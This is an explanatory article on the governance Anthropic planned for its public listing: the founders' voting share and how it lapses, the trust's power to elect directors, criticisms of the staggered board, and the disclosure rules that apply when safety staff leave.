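With three founders left, two people could direct a majority of the votes at Anthropic, a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The fifth departure would leave two founders and start the process that ends the arrangement. If there were still fewer than three founders after 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition would begin, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic would then redeem the founders' joint share and the employees' special shares without paying for them. If the joint share kept its full vote throughout the 540 days, the two remaining founders could keep directing it for about a year and a half, provided they agreed.

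Afterwards, ordinary shares would carry all the votes on general matters, up from 49.9%. The seven founders would then have about 22% of the vote between them if they had kept all their individual shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce this to between 4 and 5%.

Public shareholders would still not control the company, because the trust would keep electing most of the directors. The board would also be split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the trust elected four of seven directors, shareholders would elect the other three and might need three annual meetings to replace them all. A hostile buyer of Anthropic's shares would face the same delay and still elect only a minority of the board.

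The trust would gain most from the founders' departures, because founders and employees would lose their special shares, and with them the power to overrule it.

The chance that at least five of the seven founders leave within five years depends on how their decisions are linked. If each had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance would be about 0.8%. At 14% a year, the rate at which OpenAI lost its founders, it would be about 28%. But these founders have already left one employer as a group, so a serious quarrel might lead several of them to leave at once.

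### Criticisms of the arrangement

The most obvious objection is that very few people hold the power. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can outvote all public shareholders, who must trust that the founders mean well. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* compares Anthropic favourably with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk alone, while Anthropic's spreads it among seven colleagues. xAI's co-founders had no such share of power, and Musk's control was unaffected when all eleven left.

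Staggered board terms draw a different complaint, that they make boards less responsive to shareholders. KSL notes that most large American companies have moved to electing every director each year. Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which normally consists of independent directors.

Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised. For safety, how the trust would use its power matters more. thezvi calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that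 must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man has worked as an AI researcher.

A supermajority of Anthropic's investors may also be able to end the trust, according to a law paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, before the prospectus was public. The founders' 50.1% share now makes a supermajority hard to assemble without them, but that obstacle would disappear if their share lapsed.

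### What investors and regulators must be told

Anthropic warns investors about risks from its people as well as its models. Its prospectus describes the competition for staff and lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk, which Nolan counts among the five that stood out. The rules on the founders' share specify exactly how many departures would change who controls the company. Musk's listed companies depend on one person instead, and Tesla has warned shareholders for years that it relies heavily on him.

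American securities rules require a listed company to report some departures within four business days. This applies to directors, the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and any other executives whose pay the company must disclose. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, the company must describe the disagreement. When an officer leaves, the company only has to report the departure.

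A head of safety is usually not among the people whose departures a public company must report. Anthropic's investors would learn within days if Narasimhan left the board, but the company would not have to announce Hubinger's resignation unless he was paid enough to be among the executives whose pay it discloses. It still couldn't keep telling investors that someone oversaw its safety work after that person had left, if the false impression was important enough to affect their decisions. OpenAI, as a private company, doesn't file these reports.

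California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they govern safety internally, but not to tell the state when a particular person leaves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks the companies that sign it to make clear who is responsible for the most serious risks, but that description would probably stay the same if someone else took over the same role.

The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests borrowing from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting. Many companies must also have an outside auditor check those controls. Companies regularly disclose under the law that they have too few qualified accountants, because a shortage makes errors more likely. A similar rule for safety could require a company to tell investors that nobody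 qualified was leading its safety work, but it would not require the company to explain why its head of safety had resigned.
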